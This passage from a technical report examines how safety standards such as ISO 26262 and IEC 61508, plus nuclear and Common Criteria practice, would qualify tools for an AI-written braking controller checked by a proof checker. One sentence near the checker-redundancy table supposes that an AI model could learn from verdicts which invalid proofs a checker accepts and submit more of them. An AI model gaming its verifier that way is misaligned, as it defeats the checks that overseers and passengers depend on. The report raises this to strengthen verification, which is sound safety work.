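| Increased confidence from use | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Evaluation of the development process | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Validation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended at TCL3, recommended at TCL2 |

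The change is in the last cell. The 2011 edition highly recommended development to a safety standard at ASIL D for TCL2 tools as well.

As the potential harm from a failure grows, the preferred qualification methods shift from reviewing the tool's past record and its maker's development practices to testing the tool directly or developing it under a stricter process. At ASIL D, TCL2 and TCL3 have almost the same requirements, so a team that improves its checks from TD3 to TD2 gains very little. It would have to reach TCL1 to reduce the qualification work substantially.

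The four methods are alternatives. ISO tells users to apply an appropriate combination, prefer the more highly recommended methods and give a rationale for the choice. A single method can be enough if the rationale supports it.

Siemens chose validation for its own chip-design software. It argues that an audit can show that a vendor has a good process without showing that people followed it, and the author recalls from his time as a quality engineer that departures from process were the main cause of defects. Siemens has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells validated tools. Validation still suits proof checkers well, because engineers can write as many invalid proofs as they like and know in advance that the checker should reject every one.

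### An industrial tool chain with 37 tools

The cheapest way to deal with a TCL3 tool may be to change the process around it until it is rated TCL1. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues tried this in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (2012), on a real tool chain for automotive software that runs close to the hardware. The chain had 37 tools with 136 use cases, from writing requirements to maintenance.

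They built a model of the chain that recorded which files each tool reads and writes, how each tool could fail, and which checks or restrictions guarded against each failure. A check detects an error after it occurs, while a restriction prevents it, for example by banning a risky function of the tool. Their software computed the levels from this model. It also rejected any claim that one tool catches another's errors if no output of the second tool reaches the first.

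An example in the paper shows why this bookkeeping helps. An engineer compiles the vehicle software and runs it under a test program, which compares the results with the expected values. This comparison will very likely expose any error the compiler introduces into the vehicle software. But the same compiler also builds the test program, and if it introduces an error there, a faulty product may pass. One remedy is to repeat the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different tool for measuring how much of the code the tests exercise.

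In the team's original process, 11 of the 37 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The analysts then proposed extra checks and restrictions, most of which required little effort. One was to log every compiler call and have the user check the log for wrong settings. The new measures lowered 10 of the 11 tools to TCL1 and left one at TCL2. The model also showed which of that tool's functions needed qualification.

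The analysis took an average of two days per tool, ranging from half a day to five days. Slotosch and colleagues also applied a ready-made classification from the literature, which took an hour. It covered only 25 of the tools and marked 12 of them for qualification. At an assumed ten days per qualification, qualifying those 12 would take 120 days, compared with 60 days for analysing 25 tools and qualifying one. The calculation leaves out the time engineers spend on the extra checks in every later release. Slotosch and colleagues acknowledge that a qualified tool can save effort by making some checks unnecessary.

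The main weakness is that the TD levels in the model are estimates. The developers who used the tools reviewed them and rejected some proposed checks as unworkable, but the paper does not report how many real tool errors the remaining checks caught. Wildmoser and his co-authors leave the question of whether different analysts would reach the same results to future research. Validas developed the modelling software, so it had an interest in a favourable outcome. The drop from 11 tools to one is good evidence that a project can lower its grades with little effort, but weaker evidence that the product became safer.

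### What a third-party certificate covers

Many users leave much of this work to the tool's vendor, who hires an outside body, such as the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, to assess the tool and issue a certificate. According to the survey *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330*, many standards outside aviation, including ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50128, accept tools that such a body has already qualified. Some do so only at the less demanding levels.

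Certificates that look alike can rest on very different evidence, so anyone who relies on one needs to know what the assessors examined. According to the article in Semiconductor Engineering, certifying a TCL1 claim may involve only a review of the documents that support it. For higher levels, the assessors may evaluate the vendor's process for developing the tool, review its testing infrastructure and even inspect its premises.

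Certificates are also limited in scope. In February 2026, Altia, which makes software for vehicle displays, announced that the certification company UL Solutions had qualified its Altia Safety Monitor under Clause 11, but only for systems up to ASIL B. Certificates are also tied to versions. Elektroniknet's *Erweitertes TÜV-Zertifikat für Code-Coverage-Analyser* reports that Verifysoft had TÜV SÜD certify version 10.3 of its test coverage tool, Testwell CTC++, when it released that version. Siemens warns that some reports claim to cover all future versions of a tool, and argues that no assessor can know that.

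The assessor must also assume a particular workflow. The certification company exida begins its assessments by describing the assumed workflow, according to its *Tool Qualification and Safety Standards*. Siemens says that if a vendor's TCL1 claim relies on a particular sequence of tools that check one another, even a slight departure from that sequence voids the certificate. An article in *Semiconductor Engineering* goes further and calls it weak and risky to claim TCL1 for a chain of tools from a single vendor, partly because tools from different vendors tend to expose different problems.

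The user still has to confirm that the certificate matches the project's version, use case, workflow and ASIL. Clause 11 requires this under the heading "Validity of predetermined Tool Confidence Level or qualification". Siemens also advises users to look for disclaimers that hand responsibility for the evidence back to the customer, and to make sure that the vendor will keep the evidence for 20 years after the release date.

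The assumed workflow could be the weakest part of a proof checker's certificate. An assessor might reasonably assume that engineers write the proofs and notice when one looks odd. A project could not use a certificate that depends on this assumption if an AI model writes its proofs and nobody reads them.

### The next edition

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being prepared. The draft of its Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), has a twelve-week ballot starting on 14 October 2026. Its scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools, in the same words as the 2018 edition, but it is not clear from the scope whether the grading or the four methods will change.

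The publication date of the new edition is uncertain. Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, expected it in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. The consultancy Omnex gave the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), but it also placed the ballot on the draft a year later than ISO has now scheduled it. Omnex lists machine learning validation, including training data and neural network drift, among the gaps for the committees to close. Until the new edition appears, a project has to grade an AI model under a 2018 clause that treats it like any other tool.

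### The braking controller at ASIL D

Suppose the maker of the shuttle grades its braking controller ASIL D. If it grades the AI model, the proof checker and the program that translates the code into logic failure by failure, as Validas does, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Failure | What would catch it | TI | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | The controller can accelerate towards an obstacle | The proof checker | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
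| AI model | The controller responds too late or runs out of memory | Tests on the vehicle's own hardware | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Proof checker | It rejects a valid proof | The team, because it cannot release the controller | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Nothing | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Translator | The logical statement does not match the code | Nothing | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

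The AI model is rated TCL1, although nobody understands how it produces its code. This rating holds only if there is a strong check for every possible failure of the model, and the proof covers only one of them. The rating also depends on the checker, because high confidence that the checker will catch a bad controller requires some evidence that the checker works.

The checker itself is TCL3, the top of ISO 26262's scale, because no later step would catch its errors. Aviation's table stops at TQL-4 for such a tool. However, the evidence ISO 26262 requires at TCL3 can be fairly light. At ASIL D it highly recommends validation and development to a safety standard, but with a good rationale the maker could rely on validation alone. A thorough set of tests might then be enough, without the development records that aviation requires at TQL-4 and above.

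The maker could also try to bring the checker, A, down to TCL1 by adding a second checker, B, and letting the shuttle run only if both accept the proof. Slotosch and colleagues list independently developed, redundant tools as a very general countermeasure, and the article in Semiconductor Engineering names them as possible support for a TD1 claim. B reads the proof rather than A's output, so in the Validas model the check is the comparison of the two verdicts, which a person could make in a second.

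The claim holds only if B rejects the invalid proofs that A accepts. B's overall error rate does not settle this. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, as in the aviation example, and the AI model submits 1,000 different bad proofs for a defective controller:

| Share of A's false acceptances that B also accepts | Chance that at least one bad proof passes both |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 (independent errors) | about 0.1 per cent |
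| One in ten | about 9.5 per cent |
| All of them | about 63 per cent, the same as with A alone |

B's own error rate is the same in every row. The figures are based on the assumption that each bad proof is an independent draw. This is optimistic, because an AI model that sees the verdicts could learn which kinds of bad proof are accepted and submit more of them.

Separately written checkers would probably not both omit the comparison between a cited line and the "if" part of a rule. They are more likely to both fail because of an error in something they share. Slotosch and colleagues warn of such common causes and give the example of compilers from different makers that contain the same commercial parser, the component that reads the source text. Suppose A and B share a parser that keeps only the first 31 characters of each name, so that "obstacle_within_stopping_distance_ahead" and "obstacle_within_stopping_distance_behind"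 become identical. Both checkers would accept a proof that confuses an obstacle in front of the shuttle with one behind it, even if their rules of logic were programmed carefully.

B does not help with the translator either. If the logical statement does not match the controller's code, A and B can both correctly accept the proof, and the shuttle can still accelerate into someone. The translator stays at TCL3 unless the project checks the translation in some other way.

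If B catches A's errors, A presumably catches B's as well, so both are rated TCL1 and neither is qualified. Pothon rejects that result for aviation, but ISO 26262 allows the argument if the maker can justify the claim of high confidence. The maker could support the claim by showing that the checkers share no parser or other libraries, and by planting faults in A one at a time to see whether B rejects the bad proofs that A then accepts. For a checker of a few hundred lines, leaving A at TCL3 and validating it may well be less work than gathering evidence about two programs and how they relate.

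## General industry: IEC 61508 and its tool classes

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. Industries adapt it to their own equipment, as the car industry did in ISO 26262. It also applies directly where an industry has no standard of its own, so a regulator of AI systems might well start from it.

IEC 61508's rules for tools are simpler than those of DO-330 or ISO 26262. Under the 2010 edition, which is still in force, a tool's class depends only on the kind of work the tool does, not on the integrity level of the software or the chance that something else would catch the tool's errors. A proof checker needs very little evidence under this edition, but would need considerably more under the draft of the third.

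### Three classes of off-line tool

The classes cover off-line support tools, which help engineers to develop software but cannot directly influence the safety-related system while it runs. AbsInt, a maker of code analysers, counts proof assistants among them. The 61508 Association's *CASS Guide 508 SW IEC 61508-3 Software TOES* (2023), a checklist for assessors, reproduces the standard's definitions and examples:

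- A T1 tool generates no output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. Examples are a text editor, a configuration control tool, and a requirements or design tool that cannot generate code.
- A T2 tool supports the testing or verification of the design or the code. Its errors can leave a defect hidden but cannot directly create one in the executable software. Examples are a test harness generator, a tool that measures test coverage, and a static analyser, which examines code without running it.
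- A T3 tool generates output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. One example is an optimising compiler that produces object code with no obvious relationship to the source program.

A proof checker fits the definition of T2. The word "indirectly" in the definition of T3 leaves some room for argument, because an AI model may rewrite the controller code each time the checker rejects a proof, so the verdicts affect the final code. But test results also lead engineers to change their code, and the standard still puts test tools in T2.

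Some tools include part of their own software in the finished product, as a compiler does with its run-time library. The guide says that this part counts as safety-related software and must meet the full requirements of the standard.

### What clause 7.4.4 requires

The duties that go with each class are in clause 7.4.4 of Part 3, the software part of the standard. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, summarises the clause, and the guide turns it into a list of things for an assessor to look for. The main duties are as follows:

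| Duty of the project | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the choice of the tool | yes | yes | yes |
| Have documentation that defines the tool's behaviour and any limits on its use | no | yes | yes |
| Assess how far the project relies on the tool and how the tool's failures might affect the executable software, and act on the findings | no | yes | yes |
| Record the tool's version and settings, if it generates items that belong to the product's controlled configuration | no | yes | yes |
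| Have evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most for a proof checker. A T2 tool needs documentation of what it does, but the clause does not require evidence that the tool matches it. A checker could satisfy the clause even if its manual listed the comparison that modus ponens needs and its code left that comparison out, because nobody would have to test the checker. Even TQL-5, the least demanding level in aviation, requires the user to test the tool against its operational requirements.

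A project could therefore satisfy the clause for a proof checker with a few pages: a reason for choosing it, a manual, an assessment of what could go wrong, and a record of the version and settings. The guide goes somewhat further than the clause as EL-Sayed summarises it. It tells assessors to look for either a safety certificate or a record of reliable use for every off-line tool, though it acknowledges that certified programming tools are rare.

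The assessment of what could go wrong is the most useful of these documents. An engineer doing it carefully would list false acceptance as a failure and look for a remedy. The guide suggests working around known bugs, restricting which functions people may use, checking the tool's output, and using diverse tools for the same purpose.

For a T3 tool, the project can show conformity through a history of successful use in similar environments and applications, through validation, or both. Validation means testing the tool and recording its version, the functions tested, the results, and the reasons for any failures. The tests should reflect how the project uses the tool. For instance, if the product's code relies heavily on pointers, the compiler's tests should too. Without evidence of conformity, the project needs effective measures to control the failures that the tool might cause in the product.

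These requirements can be easy to meet in practice. EL-Sayed shows a completed entry for the compiler and related tools of a SIL 2 product. The one-sentence justification is that the industry thinks highly of the tools and the developers have used them successfully on many projects.

Vendors' certificates show how IEC 61508 differs from the car industry's ISO 26262. Ansys' *Tool Qualification Kit* describes a tool certified as both T2 under IEC 61508 and TCL3 under ISO 26262. T2 is the middle class and carries no requirement to show conformity, whereas TCL3 requires the most evidence of any ISO 26262 level.

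### Requalifying each version

Clause 7.4.4 also requires a project to qualify each new version of an off-line support tool. The project may reuse evidence from an earlier version if it can show that the changes do not affect the tool's compatibility with the rest of the tool set and that the new version is unlikely to contain new faults. According to the guide, a project cannot assume that a new version of a complex tool, such as a compiler, meets the second condition.

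The rule is slightly odd for a T2 tool, since the clause never required evidence that the first version worked. A sensible reading is that the project repeats its assessment and looks for changes that could matter.

For compilers, the guide suggests rebuilding an earlier version of the product with the new compiler, running the same tests on both builds and comparing the results. The equivalent for a proof checker is to run an archive of old proofs through the new version. The archive must include invalid proofs, because a new version that accepted everything would agree with the old one on every valid proof.

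The rule is harder to apply to the AI model that writes the controller. Under the guide, a project should be able to reconstruct any configuration baseline (a recorded state of the product and its files) and should keep the version and parameters of the tools that generated it. A team that uses a model over the internet may not learn when the vendor changes it, and cannot rerun a version that the vendor has withdrawn. The team can archive the controller and the proof, which is enough to check the proof again but not to generate the controller again.

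### The arithmetic of confidence from use

The clause does not specify how long a history of successful use must be. Annex D of Part 7 gives a calculation for existing software. The annex, quoted in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Ladkin, 2015), describes the approach as "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems, compilers and similar software.

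The calculation treats failures as arriving at random with a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 1/t, one asks how long the software would have to run before a clean record became surprising at that rate. The condition is

e^(−T/t) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ t × ln 20 ≈ 3t.

If the true rate were 1/t or worse, a clean run of 3t hours would happen at most one time in 20. For SIL 1, EL-Sayed takes t as a million hours, so the software needs about 3 million hours without failure. For 99 per cent confidence the factor is ln 100, or about 4.6. Each further SIL multiplies the hours by ten:

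| Target | Highest acceptable failure rate | Hours without failure, 95% confidence | Hours without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | one in a million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | one in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The SIL 1 claim is still possible after one recorded failure, but it then needs about 4.7 million hours at 95 per cent confidence instead of 3 million.

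EL-Sayed describes the result as 95 per cent confidence that the software will not fail within the million hours, which overstates it. The calculation only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and software that fails on average once in a million hours has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in that time.

The choice of rate is also open to question. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and these figures use the strict end of each range. One possible reason, given in Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, is that the software is only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the failures allowed to the whole. At the lenient end, SIL 1 would need 300,000 hours.

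The calculation relies on three assumptions.

*The demands are independent.* Software gives the same result whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so any randomness must come from its inputs. Ten thousand copies of a program can accumulate 3 million hours in under two weeks, but if they all did much the same thing, they provide far less evidence than 3 million hours of varied use would.

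*The future use resembles the past use.* Three million hours of summer operation are little evidence of how a braking controller will perform on ice. The guide calls for a similar pattern of use in the new application, and for a quantitative justification if a project combines hours from several versions.

*Someone notices every failure.* The guide calls for a fault database and an estimate of how many failures went unreported. It excludes blocks of licences that nobody can trace, because there is no evidence that anyone used them.

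Peter Ladkin, a software safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, thinks people often skip these conditions. In *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, a mailing-list post, he complains that the annex does not stress even its basic assumptions. He has heard of people who bring the numbers from its table to an assessor and expect approval, even for software that has gone through many versions. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. He does not object to the statistics themselves. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) call statistical evaluation an increasingly important technique that lacks practical guidance.

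A proof checker's record should be measured by the number of invalid proofs it has checked, not by hours, because a false acceptance can only happen on an invalid proof. Accepting a million valid proofs gives no evidence of how the checker treats invalid ones. Rejecting 3,000 invalid proofs without a mistake would support, at 95 per cent confidence, a false acceptance rate of at most one in 1,000. At that rate, a prover with 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting a bad proof through. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent would require a rate of about one in 100,000, and supporting that rate with the same confidence would take 300,000 rejections without a mistake.

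The three assumptions are also hard to meet in ordinary use. An AI model that submits 3,000 variants of the same mistaken argument has tested the checker on roughly one case, so the demands are not independent. A newer model may make different mistakes, so past use does not reliably predict future performance. A false acceptance causes no crash or warning, so nobody notices it. Deliberately testing the checker with invalid proofs solves this last problem.

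### Two criticisms of the 2010 edition

EL-Sayed objects that the 2010 edition does not make the qualification requirements for T2 and T3 tools proportional to the SIL. He also says that it does not require a risk assessment of tools, so no measures are in place against tool errors, even errors that affect safety.

He is largely right about the SIL. The guide lists the duties for tools under "all safety integrity levels", so the SIL does not change what a project must show about a T2 tool. It does affect the programming language and its compiler, which needs a certified validation or an assessment of its fitness "to the extent required by the SIL".

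This matters more for proof tools than for most others, because projects rely on them more as the SIL rises. The guide calls for formal methods at SIL 4. It also lets a project drop test cases for individual software modules where formal proofs can replace them, although the project must still test properties such as performance. In aviation, dropping tests because of a proof moves the proof checker from TQL-5 to TQL-4 for the most critical software, whereas under IEC 61508 the checker stays in T2 with the same requirements.

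The second criticism holds only for T1 tools, which EL-Sayed illustrates with a requirements management tool. Such a tool needs no risk analysis, although its errors can cause harm. If it silently lost the requirement that the shuttle must brake, the coasting controller would satisfy the remaining requirements. For T2 and T3 tools, the guide requires an assessment of possible failures and measures to deal with them. EL-Sayed's own summary of the clause, earlier in the presentation, includes measures to control failures attributable to a tool.

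The wording is ambiguous, however. The assessment covers failures "that may affect the executable software", and a T2 tool by definition cannot directly create errors there. On a narrow reading, a project could state that its proof checker has no such failures and do no further assessment. It makes better sense to count missed defects as well, since they remain in the software, and the requirement explicitly includes T2 tools but would otherwise demand almost nothing of them. But the clause does not prescribe a method for the assessment or a scale for its result, so a weak assessment is hard to challenge.

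### The scheme in the draft third edition

The third edition would replace the three classes with a scheme that accounts for safety impact and error detection. EL-Sayed presented the scheme from a draft in November 2024. It has three inputs.

The first is the tool impact class. Class 3 covers tools that automatically generate or transform something and can introduce errors into a safety function. Class 2 covers tools that should detect errors but can miss them. Class 1 covers tools whose errors matter little compared with human errors, and these need no qualification.

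The functional safety impact runs from 1 to 4. EL-Sayed does not define these numbers, but the lookup table's title refers to the SIL, so they presumably correspond to the SIL.

The last input is the detection level, TD. At TD1, the user detects the tool's errors on its direct input or output. At TD2, the user detects them on data derived from that input or output. TD3 applies if neither kind of detection is in place. These levels describe where errors are detected, whereas ISO 26262 uses the same labels for how confident a project is that it would detect an error.

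Together the inputs give the minimum usage level, from TUS-1 to TUS-4:

| Functional safety impact | Class 2, TD1 | Class 2, TD2 | Class 2, TD3 | Class 3, TD1 | Class 3, TD2 | Class 3, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-1 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 2 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-1 | none | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-2 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

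A proof checker is in class 2. At safety impact 4, it needs TUS-3 if nothing else would detect its errors (TD3), and TUS-1 if the user detects them directly (TD1). The usage level then determines the evidence. In the next table, HR means highly recommended and R means recommended. EL-Sayed does not explain PR, which is apparently weaker than R.

| Evidence | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
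| Usage plan and classification | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| User documentation | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Integration and assessment where the project uses the tool | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Configuration management where the project uses the tool | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tool specifications and their verification | PR | R | HR | HR |
| Tool architecture, module design and testing with coverage | PR | R | R | HR |
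| History of use | R | HR | R | R |
| Management of known problems | R | HR | HR | HR |

This answers both of EL-Sayed's criticisms, because the evidence increases with the safety impact and classifying a tool requires asking what would detect its errors. The scheme is also stricter on verification tools than aviation's. A proof checker can reach the third of four levels, where the tool's specifications and their verification become highly recommended, while aviation's table stops at TQL-4 for such a tool.

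History of use matters most at TUS-2. It matters less at TUS-3 and TUS-4, where evidence of how the developer built the tool becomes more important.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is not yet published. It reached registration for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

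The scheme remains, at least in outline. IEC's list of changes for the new edition includes new requirements for off-line support tools in Annex H. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025, makes this annex compulsory. Its headings on planning, classification and user documentation match the section numbers on EL-Sayed's slides. Neither the headings nor the list of changes gives the levels in the lookup table, so the levels may have changed since 2024.

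### The braking controller at SIL 4

If the shuttle runs on a private site, such as a factory or an airport, an authority might apply IEC 61508 and grade the braking controller SIL 4. The tools then come out as follows, assuming that SIL 4 means a safety impact of 4 in the draft:

| Tool | 2010 edition | Draft third edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI model that writes the controller | T3 | class 3, TD2: TUS-3 |
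| Proof checker | T2 | class 2, TD3: TUS-3 |
| Translator from code to logic | T2 | class 2, TD3: TUS-3 |

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires more evidence for the AI model than for the proof checker. The result under ISO 26262 was the reverse, with the model at TCL1 and the checker at TCL3. IEC 61508 puts the model in T3 because it writes code. It is hard to see how a project could show that a language model conforms to its documentation, since the documentation does not define what code the model will write for a given request. The project would have to rely instead on measures to control the model's failures, mainly the proof and the tests. That argument depends on the proof checker, which needs only its manual and an assessment.

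Under the draft, all three tools need TUS-3. The model is at TD2 because both checks on its work use data derived from its code. The proof checker examines a logical statement that the translator made from the code, and the tests run on the compiled program. TUS-3 calls for verified specifications of the tool. This may be impossible for the AI model, but it is a modest task for a checker of a few hundred lines, because the rules of the logic supply most of the specification.

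The project could lower two of these levels. Adding a second proof checker that reads the same certificate would bring the first down to TD1 and TUS-1, provided that the two do not share a faulty parser, because the second checker works on the first's direct input. The translator could reach TUS-1 if an engineer compared the logical statement with the code. That may be practical even though the proof is too long to read, because the statement can be far shorter than its proof.

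At SIL 3, the proof checker would need only TUS-2, even if nothing else could detect its errors. In that case, history of use is highly recommended, but verification of the tool's specifications is only recommended. For a checker of AI-written proofs, these priorities should be reversed, because a clean history proves little.

The tool classes would probably stop applying if the operator installed the proof checker in the shuttle, so that the vehicle itself refused any controller update without a valid proof. The checker would then influence the safety-related system directly and would have to meet the requirements for SIL 4 software. The guide's list for that level includes formal methods and tests that exercise every condition in the code. The checker in Ciliberto and colleagues' contract scheme is in a similar position, since it tests each action while the AI agent is running. A small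 checker in a simple language might meet the SIL 4 requirements.

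## Proof tools that regulators have assessed: PVS, Coq and CompCert

Authorities have already had to decide how far to rely on machine-checked proofs. Canada's nuclear regulator had to do so in the 1990s for PVS, a theorem prover that engineers used on a reactor shutdown system. France's cybersecurity agency has published rules for proofs in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in Coq, has gone through qualification for nuclear use. None of these cases followed DO-330, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, and in each the proof was only part of the evidence.

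### PVS at the Darlington nuclear station

Darlington is a nuclear station east of Toronto with four reactors. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994), each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects liquid poison into the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. In 1982 the operator, Ontario Hydro, decided to put the decision logic of both systems on computers, which nobody in Canada had done before.

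The regulator received the finished software in the late 1980s and was unsure how to assess it. Lawford (2015), in *Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification of a Nuclear Shutdown System*, recounts that the regulator brought in the computer scientist David Parnas, who found the testing rigorous but the requirements too vague. On his advice, engineers made one set of tables from the requirements and another from the code. An independent team then tried to prove by hand, in Excel spreadsheets, that the two sets were equivalent. Reviewers checked the team's steps to catch individual mistakes. The regulator accepted that the system would operate safely but considered it unmaintainable, and licensed it for a fixed number of years on condition that Ontario Hydro redesign the software.

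The redesign ended in early 1999. The rod system's software had 60 modules and 40,000 lines of code, including comments, and handled 84 inputs and 27 outputs (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012, *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*). Without comments and blank lines, it had about 12,000 lines, and the other system's software had about 17,000 (Lawford, Froebel and Moum, 2001, *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification*).

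This time the engineers wrote both the requirements and the design as tables from the start. Each table lists conditions and gives a result for each one. No two conditions may hold at once, and at least one must always hold. A braking table with the conditions "obstacle closer than 12 metres" and "obstacle farther than 12 metres" breaks the second rule, because it gives no result at exactly 12 metres.

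The engineers then had to prove that the design met the requirements:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The right-hand side applies IN first, then SOF, then OUT. REQ, the required behaviour, maps physical quantities to the outputs that should follow. IN describes how the sensors turn those quantities into numbers, SOF describes what the software does with the numbers, and OUT describes how the results drive the equipment. For instance, a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin might become 3.4 volts at the sensor and then the number 2785, which the software converts back to 500 kelvin.

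This equation was too large to prove in one piece, so the engineers split most of the work into blocks, each with a smaller equation:

SOFᵢ ∘ Absᵢ₋₁ = Absᵢ ∘ REQᵢ

The person doing the verification writes Abs, a function that translates values in the requirements into the design's format. The equation holds if translating and then running the design's step gives the same result as performing the required step and then translating.

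A bad translation would make such a proof worthless. If the translation turned both "shut down" and "keep running" into 0, a design that always produced 0 would satisfy the equation. The engineers therefore also had to show that the output stage recovered the original outputs from the translated ones, which it could not do if both had become 0.

A custom tool read the tables from the project's word-processor files and generated a PVS file for each block. The engineers proved roughly 70 per cent of more than 200 blocks in PVS and argued the rest by hand, because those involved timing or the program's main execution thread. They had not used PVS before a week-long course, yet one person needed less than two weeks per system to complete the proofs and document any discrepancies. After a change to the documents, the team could rerun all the proofs overnight.

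Lawford recalls that he had to qualify PVS for this work, though he warns that his memory may be fuzzy. He adds that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would have made his work much easier. Under that edition, a proof tool is T2 and needs no evidence that it conforms to its documentation. Lawford and Wassyng explain that the project also did by hand everything it did with the formal tools, because regulators give little credit to a tool that could be a single point of failure.

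The people who did the manual work used the tables, so they could notice errors in the translation into PVS as well as errors made by PVS itself. A second theorem prover that read the same translated files could not have detected the translation errors. The word-processor tools checked the tables for gaps and overlapping conditions, and PVS repeated those checks. The regulator agreed to the development process in principle beforehand and then audited samples of the verification.

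This arrangement was cautious and gave PVS very little certification credit. It did give the project a second verifier that was unaffected by the engineers' expectations and could repeat its work overnight. But the arrangement depends on proofs that people can do by hand, and the shuttle's proof is too long for anyone to read, so nobody could duplicate it by hand.

For future projects, Lawford and Wassyng propose replacing the manual work with a second tool. Lawford describes a toolbox that sends each table to two provers, PVS and CVC3. His literal reading of the standards exempts both provers but not the toolbox, because both provers depend on the toolbox's internal copy of the table.

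### ANSSI's rules for Coq

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. A developer submits a product with evidence, and an evaluator examines both. At the higher evaluation levels, the evidence can include a formal proof. The French agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria wrote their Coq rules to clarify what they expect of developers and evaluators, according to *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020). The rules restrict how a developer may use Coq and specify what the evaluator should inspect, but they do not qualify Coq once and for all.

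As in other proof assistants, a kernel checks every finished proof in Coq. But ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021) warns that trust in Coq cannot be reduced to trust in its kernel. It also depends on whether the kernel received the statement that the user had in mind, and on what happened to the result afterwards. The main rules are as follows:

| Rule | Fault it guards against |
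|---|---|
| The developer starts with the latest release and records the version, and the evaluator looks it up in Coq's list of critical bugs | A known bug in Coq that affects the proof |
| The evaluator rechecks the compiled proofs, including libraries, with a separate program, coqchk | A compiled file that someone altered, or an extension that tricked the kernel |
| The developer leaves Coq's type checks on and avoids two named options | Settings that can make the logic inconsistent |
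| The developer does not use the commands that accept a goal without proof | A theorem with a missing proof |
| The developer uses only the logical axioms in Coq's standard library, and lists them | An added axiom that contradicts Coq's logic |
| The developer supplies an example that satisfies all the hypotheses about the product's environment | Hypotheses that contradict one another |
| The developer shows that every new type has at least one member, or justifies the lack of such a proof | A claim about "every obstacle" that holds only because the type contains no obstacles |
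| The developer writes the main theorems with explicit types and parentheses | An evaluator who misreads what the theorem claims |

Rechecking is necessary because Coq saves each proof in a compiled file and later loads that file without checking it again, so someone could alter it in between. An extension written in OCaml can also change data after the kernel has verified it. The coqchk program loads no extensions and runs the type checker on everything again, including the libraries. The evaluator must confirm from coqchk's output that it checked the main theorems. If coqchk finds an inconsistency, the related part of the evaluation fails.

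If coqchk never finishes, ANSSI requires the evaluator to report this and allows the developer to use only the extensions that come with Coq's standard library. Leroy (2015) noted in *How much is CompCert's proof worth, qualification-wise?* that coqchk did not work at the time and was not independent. A checker that is not independent still exposes an altered file, but it may share a fault with the kernel.

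The rules about hypotheses and empty types address a different danger, a valid proof of a useless theorem. Suppose the shuttle's proof assumes in one place that the brakes always respond within half a second and in another that they always take at least a second. These hypotheses contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, Coq would accept a proof that the shuttle never hits anyone. To rule this out, the developer must describe at least one situation in which all the hypotheses are true together. The situation can be simple and need not resemble the product.

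ANSSI's worked example contains an error. In the example, a permission may grant an action, and the system can merge two permissions into one. One hypothesis is that if neither permission grants an action, the merged permission does not grant it either. To show that the hypotheses are consistent, the example represents permissions and actions as whole numbers. Merging takes the larger of two numbers, and a permission grants an action if its number is at least as large as the action's. The developer must then prove that if both permissions are smaller than the action, so is the larger of the two. But the document reverses the inequalities, giving the statement that if both permissions are larger than the action, so is the larger of the two. This is also true, so a proof checker would accept it, but it is not the hypothesis. Coq can detect such a mismatch if the developer declares the hypotheses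 in one of the three forms that ANSSI recommends, because Coq then compares the example with them.

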